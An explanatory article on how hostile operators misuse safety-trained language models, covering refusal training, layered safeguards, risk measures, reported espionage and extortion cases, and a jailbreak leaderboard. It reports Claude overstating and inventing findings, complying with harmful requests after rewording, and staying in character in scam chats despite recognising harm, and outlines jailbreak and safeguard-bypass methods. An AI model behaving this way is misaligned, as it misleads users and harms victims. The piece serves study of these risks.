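# Misuse of safety-trained AI models by hostile operators, and how developers report the risk that remains

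## Safety training, hostile operators and the risk that remains

Misuse of an AI model is the deliberate use of the model to cause harm. The models discussed here are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Many of their skills are dual use. For example, the ability to find a flaw in a program helps both engineers trying to fix it and intruders trying to exploit it. Developers therefore train their models to refuse harmful requests and add further defences in case a model fails to refuse. Together, these defences are called safeguards. Some people still get past them, as spies and criminals did with Claude in 2025 and 2026. This raises the questions of how well safeguards hold against such people and how a developer should report the risk that remains.

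### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which gives it broad abilities but no safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, describes the training that usually follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example exchanges, including some in which a dangerous request is refused. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. In a newer variant, another AI system does much of the comparing, using written principles. Developers typically combine these methods. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

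Each training example makes the model more likely to refuse the prompt in that example and prompts that resemble it. A limited set of examples can therefore cover requests that nobody wrote down, even though the finished model contains no list of forbidden topics. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusal, uses K(x′, x) for the similarity between a trained prompt x and another prompt x′ at a given step of training. The greater the similarity, the more training on x raises the probability that the model refuses x′.

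Refusal training can also cause errors because its effect spreads to prompts that resemble the training examples. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tracked how likely it was to refuse a harmful prompt, a harmless prompt that sounded harmful, and an ordinary one. Early in training, the model tended to refuse even the ordinary prompt. The paper focuses on refusals of harmless requests, but by the same mechanism, training should have less effect on harmful requests that look little like the training examples. The experiment did not measure this, but it would help explain why jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, exist.

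There is plenty of evidence that refusals can be bypassed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), describe safeguards as often brittle and note that models will often comply with a harmful request once an adversary rewords it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities in place, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the change. It is less clear how generally this holds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the research, discusses a "shallow alignment hypothesis", on which some training alters refusals more readily than it alters knowledge and reasoning. Studies of selected models fit the hypothesis, and in some model families researchers have located particular components tied to refusal. The survey warns against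 concluding from this that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

A model also has to answer without knowing who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Claude should therefore decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm. It should help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. For a short list of dangers, including mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, the constitution tells Claude to refuse whatever the argument. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues concede in the preface that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Even if Claude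 followed the policy perfectly, it would sometimes help someone who intends harm, because an honest and a dishonest request can be word for word the same.

### The layers around the model

Developers combine trained refusals with other safeguards, an approach usually called defence in depth. In a July 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists four layers: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. OpenAI describes a similar set of layers for its Astra model, with trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of threats.

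A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Some classifiers read the text. Others, known as probes, read the model's internal activations, which takes less computing power and adds little delay. Every classifier needs a threshold, and wherever the developer sets it, the classifier will block some harmless content and miss some dangerous content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. This "safety margin" means that ordinary users sometimes have harmless requests refused.

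Access controls determine who can use a model and which of its abilities they can use. A developer may check identities, release a new model to a small group before the public, or reserve a version with fewer restrictions for vetted researchers. Monitoring works more slowly. Staff and automated systems review stored activity for patterns that a check on a single message would miss, and human reviewers take the ambiguous cases. The response depends on how serious the case is. According to SC Media, OpenAI may block the output, send the prompt to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement, and it has banned accounts linked to state-sponsored groups.

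Layers of safeguards help most when they fail independently. Suppose two layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. But if the same disguise works on both, about one in ten still gets through, and the second layer adds very little. Developers therefore test their safeguards in combination as well as individually.

Attackers can also succeed through persistence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in its November update that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. The review gives this figure alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, so it may not apply to jailbreaks that users type in themselves. If the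 attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that result. The same safeguard could then be described as stopping 93% of attempts, which sounds much better than failing against half of determined attackers. Account bans help because they limit how often an attacker can try.

### Where the hostile operator stands

An adversarial operator is a person or group that runs a model to cause harm. Some developers use "operator" more narrowly. Anthropic uses it for a company or individual that accesses Claude through the API, which lets other software use the model, typically to build a product. These operators are usually harmless, and an adversarial operator may never build a product. The operator's position matters for safety because it determines which safeguards still work.

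**A customer of the developer's service.** This operator has an account, perhaps under a false name, and sends requests to a model on computers that the developer controls. All the layers apply, so the model may refuse, a classifier may block the exchange, and the developer can study the account's history and close it. A banned customer can try to sign up again as a new one, so the effectiveness of a ban depends largely on the identity check at sign-up.

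Some hostile operators use another customer's stolen login or API key, the string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the service. The requests still go through the developer's computers, so safety training and classifiers work as before. Access controls have already failed, and if the victim had permission to use a less restricted version of the model, the thief has it too. Monitoring still detects the activity but attributes it to the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, its traffic mixed with that of the keys' owners. Cancelling a key stops the thief from using it but also interrupts the victim's business, and a thief with more keys switches to another.

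A hostile operator may run a private copy of a model, either because the developer published the weights for anyone to download or because someone stole the weights of a closed model. The developer's classifiers, logs and bans then no longer apply. The copy keeps its safety training, but the operator can weaken it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. Developers can also filter the original training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. This protection stays with the copy too, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that a user can get around it by supplying the missing knowledge. The developer also can't easily take back a release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that once weights are widely available, the options for containing their spread are severely limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that misuse of open-weight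 models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a policy research institute.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute makes a related distinction between unauthorised use, where someone such as a hostile customer abuses access the developer granted, and unauthorised access, where someone such as a thief breaks in. A person who downloads an open-weight model and uses it to commit crimes has not broken into anything, which is partly why better security at the developer does not help in that case.

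### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, whereas misalignment occurs when the model acts against its instructions or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* separates misuse risks from risks from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

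Misuse differs from misalignment in that a person intended the result, though the two can look alike because a jailbroken model also departs from what its developer trained it to do. A criminal who directs a model to break into a company is misusing it, even if the model then works for hours without supervision. It is misalignment when an engineer asks for a routine repair and the model breaks into a neighbouring system to finish the job. Classifiers and monitoring can help against both, but the developer needs different evidence for misuse, including how many attackers there are, what they want and what else they could use. The cases that follow concern misuse.

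### Inherent, residual and marginal risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Inherent risk, a term common in auditing, is the risk before anyone applies safeguards. AI developers seldom use the term; the Frontier Model Forum writes of an "unmitigated baseline". Residual risk is what remains after all safeguards are counted. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible.

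Marginal risk depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with other available tools. Uplift is worth measuring because blocking an answer that anyone can find elsewhere inconveniences honest users and barely hinders attackers. But uplift shrinks as the alternatives improve. If five developers release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully report that its model adds little risk beyond the other four, even though the world has become less safe. It seems better to publish both absolute and marginal risk, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report. The blogger Zvi (2026) welcomed that choice in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

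An example with invented numbers shows how much the measures can differ. Two imaginary services face attackers for a year. For simplicity, every attempt that nobody stops leads to an attack that does $60,000 of damage.

| Invented figures | Service A | Service B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 500 |
| Share that gets past refusals and classifiers | 1% | 60% |
| Share of those caught before harm | 10% | 90% |
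| Attacks that go through | 900 | 30 |
| Damage per attack with the model | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Damage the same attacker would do with other tools | $10,000 | $59,000 |
| Uplift per attack | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| **Inherent risk** | $6 billion | $30 million |
| **Residual risk** | $54 million | $1.8 million |
| **Marginal risk** | $45 million | $30,000 |

For Service A, 1% of 100,000 attempts is 1,000, and monitoring catches 100 of these, leaving 900. Multiplying the 900 by the damage per attack gives the residual risk, and multiplying by the uplift gives the marginal risk. Attackers the service stops may still do harm with other tools, but that harm does not count against the model because they would have done it anyway.

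Service A's bypass rate, the kind of figure a jailbreak test yields, is sixty times lower than Service B's, but its residual risk is thirty times higher and its marginal risk 1,500 times higher. Service A has many more attackers, catches few of those who get past its refusals, and gives each of them a great deal of extra help. Service B's refusals fail more than half the time, but its monitoring catches most of the resulting misuse, and the attackers it misses could have done nearly as much damage without the service.

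Marginal risk also depends on whether the operator holds the model's weights. If the same attackers held them, every attempt would get past the safeguards and nobody would catch any. Service A's marginal risk would rise from $45 million to $5 billion, and Service B's from $30,000 to $500,000. Service B's $500,000 is still below Service A's original $45 million, so a weak model with no working safeguards can add less risk than a strong model with good ones.

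Real developers have to guess at most of these inputs. They can count only the attempts they detect. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that testers may lack a real attacker's time, resources and specialist knowledge, and that some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run. It suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they expect in the real world, where attackers keep learning how to misuse a model and get around its safeguards. The margin should be wider where the risk is more severe or less certain.

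## Spies and criminals who used Claude, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates misuse of Claude and publishes some of its findings. Its reports of November 2025 and September 2026 are among the most detailed public accounts of what hostile operators do with a safety-trained model.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected intruders using Claude to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's term for people it catches abusing AI.) The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic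 confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. People chose the targets, and several copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. The software paused for a person's approval at a few points, such as before a break-in or before data left the victim's network. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

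Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the state-backed group's tactical work. It based the estimate on the pace and pattern of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. The figure describes how the group divided its labour but doesn't measure uplift, which depends on how much the group could have done without Claude. Claude mostly ran standard, freely available security programs, and the group presumably has people who can run them too. Claude probably helped mainly by saving the group a great deal of skilled labour.

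Claude's safety training should have led it to refuse. The operators got its help by lying about who they were and what the work was for, and the campaign shows that honest and dishonest requests can look the same. The attack got past Claude's refusals but went on long enough for monitoring to detect it. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and alerting the authorities and some of the affected organisations. The company does not name the model version or say how many requests Claude refused.

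Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but defenders cannot count on it for long, since developers are trying to make their models more accurate for everybody. In its next report, the company described operations that attacked several victims at once, for hours or days, with very little supervision.

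### Seven areas of harm and a measure of uplift

That next report came out on 10 September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* calls it the company's most detailed account of Claude misuse. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities).

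Claude's older model tiers are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in rising order of capability. The Mythos class, which includes Fable, is a tier above them. Anthropic found misuse of all three older tiers, but only one case involving the Mythos class, which was a distillation case. The company does not say which of the older tiers the two hacking groups described below used.

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. It considers the speed, scale and depth of an operation but does not define these terms further. In the cases, speed appears to mean how quickly an attacker gets from first access to theft, scale how many victims or how much data one operator can handle, and depth how far the operator can get into an unfamiliar system or subject. The report contains observations, such as a breach that took three hours, and the investigators' judgement that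 the same work would once have needed a team, but it contains no uplift scores.

So far in this report, uplift has meant how much a model helps an attacker compared with the other tools they have, which by 2026 include other AI models. Anthropic compares Claude with no AI at all, which will usually make the uplift look larger. Several of the operators it caught were already using alternatives. The dating-app studio described below used other companies' models for some tasks, and a Chinese military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude. Without Claude, these operators may still have had an AI assistant, though a worse one.

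Anthropic also cautions that how autonomously the AI acted is separate from how much harm the attack did. Automation makes an attack cheaper and faster, but in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. An automation figure like the 80 to 90% for GTG-1002 is therefore a poor measure of how bad an attack was.

### Russian espionage: GTG-20006

Anthropic describes GTG-20006 as a Russian espionage operation and considers it consistent with public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

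The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

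GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to target to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The most worrying use was to hide its malware. Security products recognise known malware, so an attacker whose tools have been exposed normally has to stop and rebuild them, which gives defenders time. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its tools and, if so, alter the tools until they were no longer detected. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond. Nobody has yet measured how often that happens in practice.

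Anthropic reports no refusals by Claude in this case. The company disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate, but it does not explain how it found the group or how long the group had been using Claude. Without access to Claude, the spies would still have had the malware they had already built and the data they had already stolen. Findings that Microsoft had published in July 2026 partly confirm the case. They cover one of the group's methods, which was to exploit hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach hotel guests.

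### Extortion with stolen keys: GTG-50014

GTG-50014 is a set of criminals who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. The criminals in GTG-50014 seem to have worked separately, with their own tools, towards the same goal.

Claude helped the operators search for exposed passwords and keys, understand unfamiliar systems, and write the programs that copied the data out. One French-speaking operator collected 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for secrets that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in a separate theft of login tokens for more than 40 companies, which took about 34 hours. Anthropic adds that the operators often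 did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the AI. This is probably the report's clearest example of what Anthropic means by depth.

The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In one case they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so human review the next day would have been too late.

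During several break-ins, the criminals also found the victim's own AI keys. They used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic notes that a stolen key lets the thief hide who is responsible, run attacks at the owner's expense, or sell the access. All the keys came from customers' systems, and the criminals did not breach Anthropic itself.

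Anthropic again does not describe Claude refusing any requests. It banned the accounts it linked to the group, added measures to detect the same people if they return, and worked with the authorities and the victims. But account bans could not by themselves stop the traffic that used keys stolen from victims.

### Where Claude refused

Refusals appear more often in the rest of the report, but they rarely ended an operation by themselves. The Iranian operator GTG-30006 was building surveillance malware for use against people in Iran. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent on less obvious requests. The operator still got a working implant that could record keystrokes and take screenshots.

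In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but let others through. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. In another case, a student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude to write a report on suppressing unrest. Claude declined at first but, when asked again, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. Anthropic acknowledges that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

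Some harmful projects involve almost no requests that a model would refuse. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, and advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked with at least 25,000 people. Each exchange resembled ordinary role-play and did not reveal the plan to extract money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its private reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character anyway, so better detection would not have helped in those conversations.

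Bans can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the platform uses local models and can run without Claude.

### The biological cases

Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. In all five, people got around the controls that block access from countries Anthropic does not serve. The company withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they intended harm.

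| Research | Claude model | Claude's contribution | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus with greater transmissibility and immune evasion | Not named | Later editing of research documents | Blocked the grant application |
| Bird flu adapted to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Study planning, data analysis, editing | Kept the work off stronger models |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
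| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to optimise toxins | Not named | Help in developing both | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Not named | Research support and progress reports | Let most of the work through |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute that would have given the virus new or stronger properties. Anthropic traced the request to an online platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse, so blocking Claude may have made little difference to what the scientists could find out. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

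In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic credits its classifiers with keeping the work off its more capable models, and estimates that the weaker ones gave limited, mostly clerical help. This is plausible, but it is Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguard. The researcher appeared to have access to real virus samples, so even modest help might have been of practical use.

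The orthopoxvirus application shows how hard it is to separate beneficial research from dangerous research. It proposed removing a gene to weaken a virus, which is useful for vaccines, but the same knowledge could help somebody preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. The classifier allowed the application and most of the venom and toxin work. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. That purpose doesn't cover an expert designing a new molecule that might become either a painkiller or a poison.

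Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably tell what an expert intends and that developers should reserve their models' strongest biological abilities for verified users. The cases support the first conclusion well but the second less clearly, because several of these scientists reached Claude through intermediaries, and an identity check only helps if it applies to the person asking.

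Whether all five cases count as misuse is also debatable. The scientists broke Anthropic's rules on where people may use Claude, but nobody has shown that they used it in order to cause harm, which is part of the earlier definition of an adversarial operator. Anthropic answers that scientists may not know what a state programme is for. It cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

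### Why no cyberattacks appeared on the strongest models

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. If the safeguards explain this finding, it is very good news, because these models could do the most damage. But at least two other explanations would also fit the finding.

There is some direct evidence that the safeguards work, though it comes from a single case. The Chinese AI company Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models and tried Fable first. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, and Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' protections to be weaker. The case shows how a determined adversary chose between models, but Zhipu was collecting training data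 rather than breaking into anybody's network.

Restricted and recent access explains at least part of the result. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* records that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to a closed network of partners. Fable 5 followed on 9 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public could use Fable for less than three of the nine months that the September report covers, and customers lost access for part of that time. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties in the spring could not have used Fable because it was not out yet. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. Access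 controls stopped every attempt, so the case provides no evidence about whether the model would have refused the group's requests.

The third possibility is that Anthropic did not detect the use. According to its *Threat Intelligence* report, the company learns of misuse through its detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Someone skilled enough to get past Fable's classifiers might also be better than most at avoiding the investigators. An operation that began in August could easily have gone unnoticed until after the report came out.

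Bloomberg Government reports that when Fable blocks a question about cybersecurity or biology, another model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead. A hostile user who chose Fable might have ended up using Opus, and Anthropic does not specify which model it would list in such a case.

The timing probably explains much of the absence, and Zhipu's retreat suggests that the safeguards contributed. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to publish how many hostile attempts it detected on Fable and on Opus over the same weeks, relative to each model's usage. Even a much lower rate on Fable would not show whether the attackers gave up or, like Zhipu, went elsewhere.

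### What selected cases can show

Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and it states that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so they don't show what most misuse looks like. The company also has an interest in publishing dramatic cases, which make its investigators look effective and its models powerful, and in leaving out cases it handled badly. The report does include embarrassing details, such as Claude's repeated compliance in one of the Chinese surveillance cases. These are more believable because Anthropic had a reason to omit them.

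A report can include only misuse that somebody detected. If next year's report contains twice as many cases, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. Anthropic's claim that AI's role in attacks is becoming more autonomous has a similar problem, because a team looking for novel cases will tend to pick the most autonomous ones.

Nobody can calculate the rate of successful misuse either, because that would require knowing the number of hostile attempts, including those nobody noticed. Martin observes that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The closest Anthropic comes is a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This helps put the five biological cases in proportion, but it doesn't show how many dangerous projects the sweep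 missed.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misuse is possible. These cases show that spies and criminals have obtained substantial help from safety-trained models, and that some returned after a ban. They also give a minimum for the harm done, but they cannot show whether safeguards stop most attackers or whether Claude is safer than its rivals. Estimating residual risk requires data on both questions, and developers try to supply some of it in the formal risk reports discussed later.

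The evidence would be even weaker if companies didn't disclose such cases. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned after the September report that Anthropic's openness could bring it damaging press coverage. In a post that Martin quotes, he argued that companies will stop sharing unless someone gives them a reason to continue or requires them to.

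### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published misuse reports since 2024, and its recent ones are narrower than Anthropic's. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026), covers romance scams, other frauds and covert influence campaigns. In August the company reported on a single Russian influence campaign that promoted a dubious think tank. Some of the researchers the think tank listed say they had no connection with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

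The latest report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on 8 October 2026 and describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. The Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Anthropic grades influence operations by how far they spread, using six categories. Its highest grade in September was Category 4, for Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic.

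An operation can fall in a high category even if AI did little of the work. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operation had a large reach, but ChatGPT may have helped it only a little.

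OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found people fitting AI into their existing routines rather than building new ones around it, whereas Anthropic describes whole operations built around AI agents. The difference could come from the models, the people each one attracts, the year between the reports, or what each company chooses to publish, so it doesn't establish that criminals prefer Claude.

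Google offers less to compare. Anthropic mentions a threat tracker on hostile distillation that Google published earlier in 2026, but it overlaps with only one of the seven areas in the September report. Readers cannot use the three companies' misuse reports to rank their safeguards without common definitions and counts from all three.

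## Four models put through the same jailbreak test

A shared test compares companies' safeguards more fairly than their misuse reports can. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, attacked leading models from four companies with the same collection of jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that hundreds of the jailbreaks worked reliably on two of the models and none did on the other two. But expert testers had already got past the safeguards of both companies whose models withstood these jailbreaks.

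### How the test worked

The four models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tested them through their developers' APIs, so the jailbreaks had to get past each company's classifiers and filters as well as the model's trained refusals. The test used ordinary chat, without tools or long tasks.

FAR.AI prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. Language models wrote the requests, and outside specialists reviewed the technical half. When FAR.AI sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable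 5 to none.

The jailbreaks came from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. Every jailbreak was static, meaning that FAR.AI did not change it in response to the model's answers.

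Running every jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues screened the jailbreaks in three rounds. A jailbreak first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Those that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (three-quarters) in one or more domains. The screening should have eliminated few universal jailbreaks, since one that works on three-quarters of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first round.

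### How the answers were graded

Three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1. The first rated how fully the answer complied, the second rated whether it addressed the request, and the third rated how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. FAR.AI had compiled the checklists from a jailbroken model's answers. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 on the checklist.

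To test the graders, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders matched the final labels on 89% of the answers. They wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. These figures slightly overstate the graders' accuracy, because staff rechecked only the 84 answers where the graders and the first labels disagreed. Any correction could therefore only raise the agreement, which started at 86%.

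The missed successes matter because a jailbreak must score at least 54 out of 72 to count as universal. If the graders missed 23.6% of successes everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 55. In biology, where they missed a third, it would score 48 and fail. Some universal jailbreaks may therefore have gone uncounted, although ten were still counted in biology for the older Grok 4.3. False alarms matter much less because even in chemistry, where they were most common at 7.6%, they would add only five or six successes out of 72.

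Nearly all of this evidence about errors comes from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after review, found no real jailbreaks. This is good news about those models, but it leaves the graders' miss rate on well-defended models unknown.

### Two weak models and two zeros

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one by random search |
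|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

With an expert's help, the share of jailbreaks that were universal rose from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random and expert-guided jailbreaks succeeded on much the same combinations of the two models and five domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert did not seem to discover new kinds of weakness. For models this easy to jailbreak, a random test without an expert gives a good idea of where a skilled attacker would succeed.

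Results were poor except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Even Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 80% and 97% of plain biological requests, respectively, before the model produced any text. Both companies can evidently build such a filter, but Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked almost nothing this way in the other domains. Unlike Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

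Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero for different reasons. Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked every plain request in all five domains before the model answered. GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked most biological and cyber requests at that stage but let through nearly all the chemical ones, which its other safeguards then stopped. The test included no harmless requests, so a service that refused every request would also have scored zero. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes cyber safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before and sometimes hinder honest users.

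The $58 and $278 figures are averages that FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first jailbreak that passes a reliability check. Outside biology, this estimate was $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both calculations assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

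FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it says $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. Under the test's definition, a universal jailbreak needs to work in only one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Turning a zero into a price

FAR.AI's more detailed cost estimate roughly multiplies the price of one query by the number of queries spent on each candidate jailbreak and by the number of candidates an attacker would expect to try before one works. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. If no candidate works, the expected number of tries and the estimated cost are both infinite.

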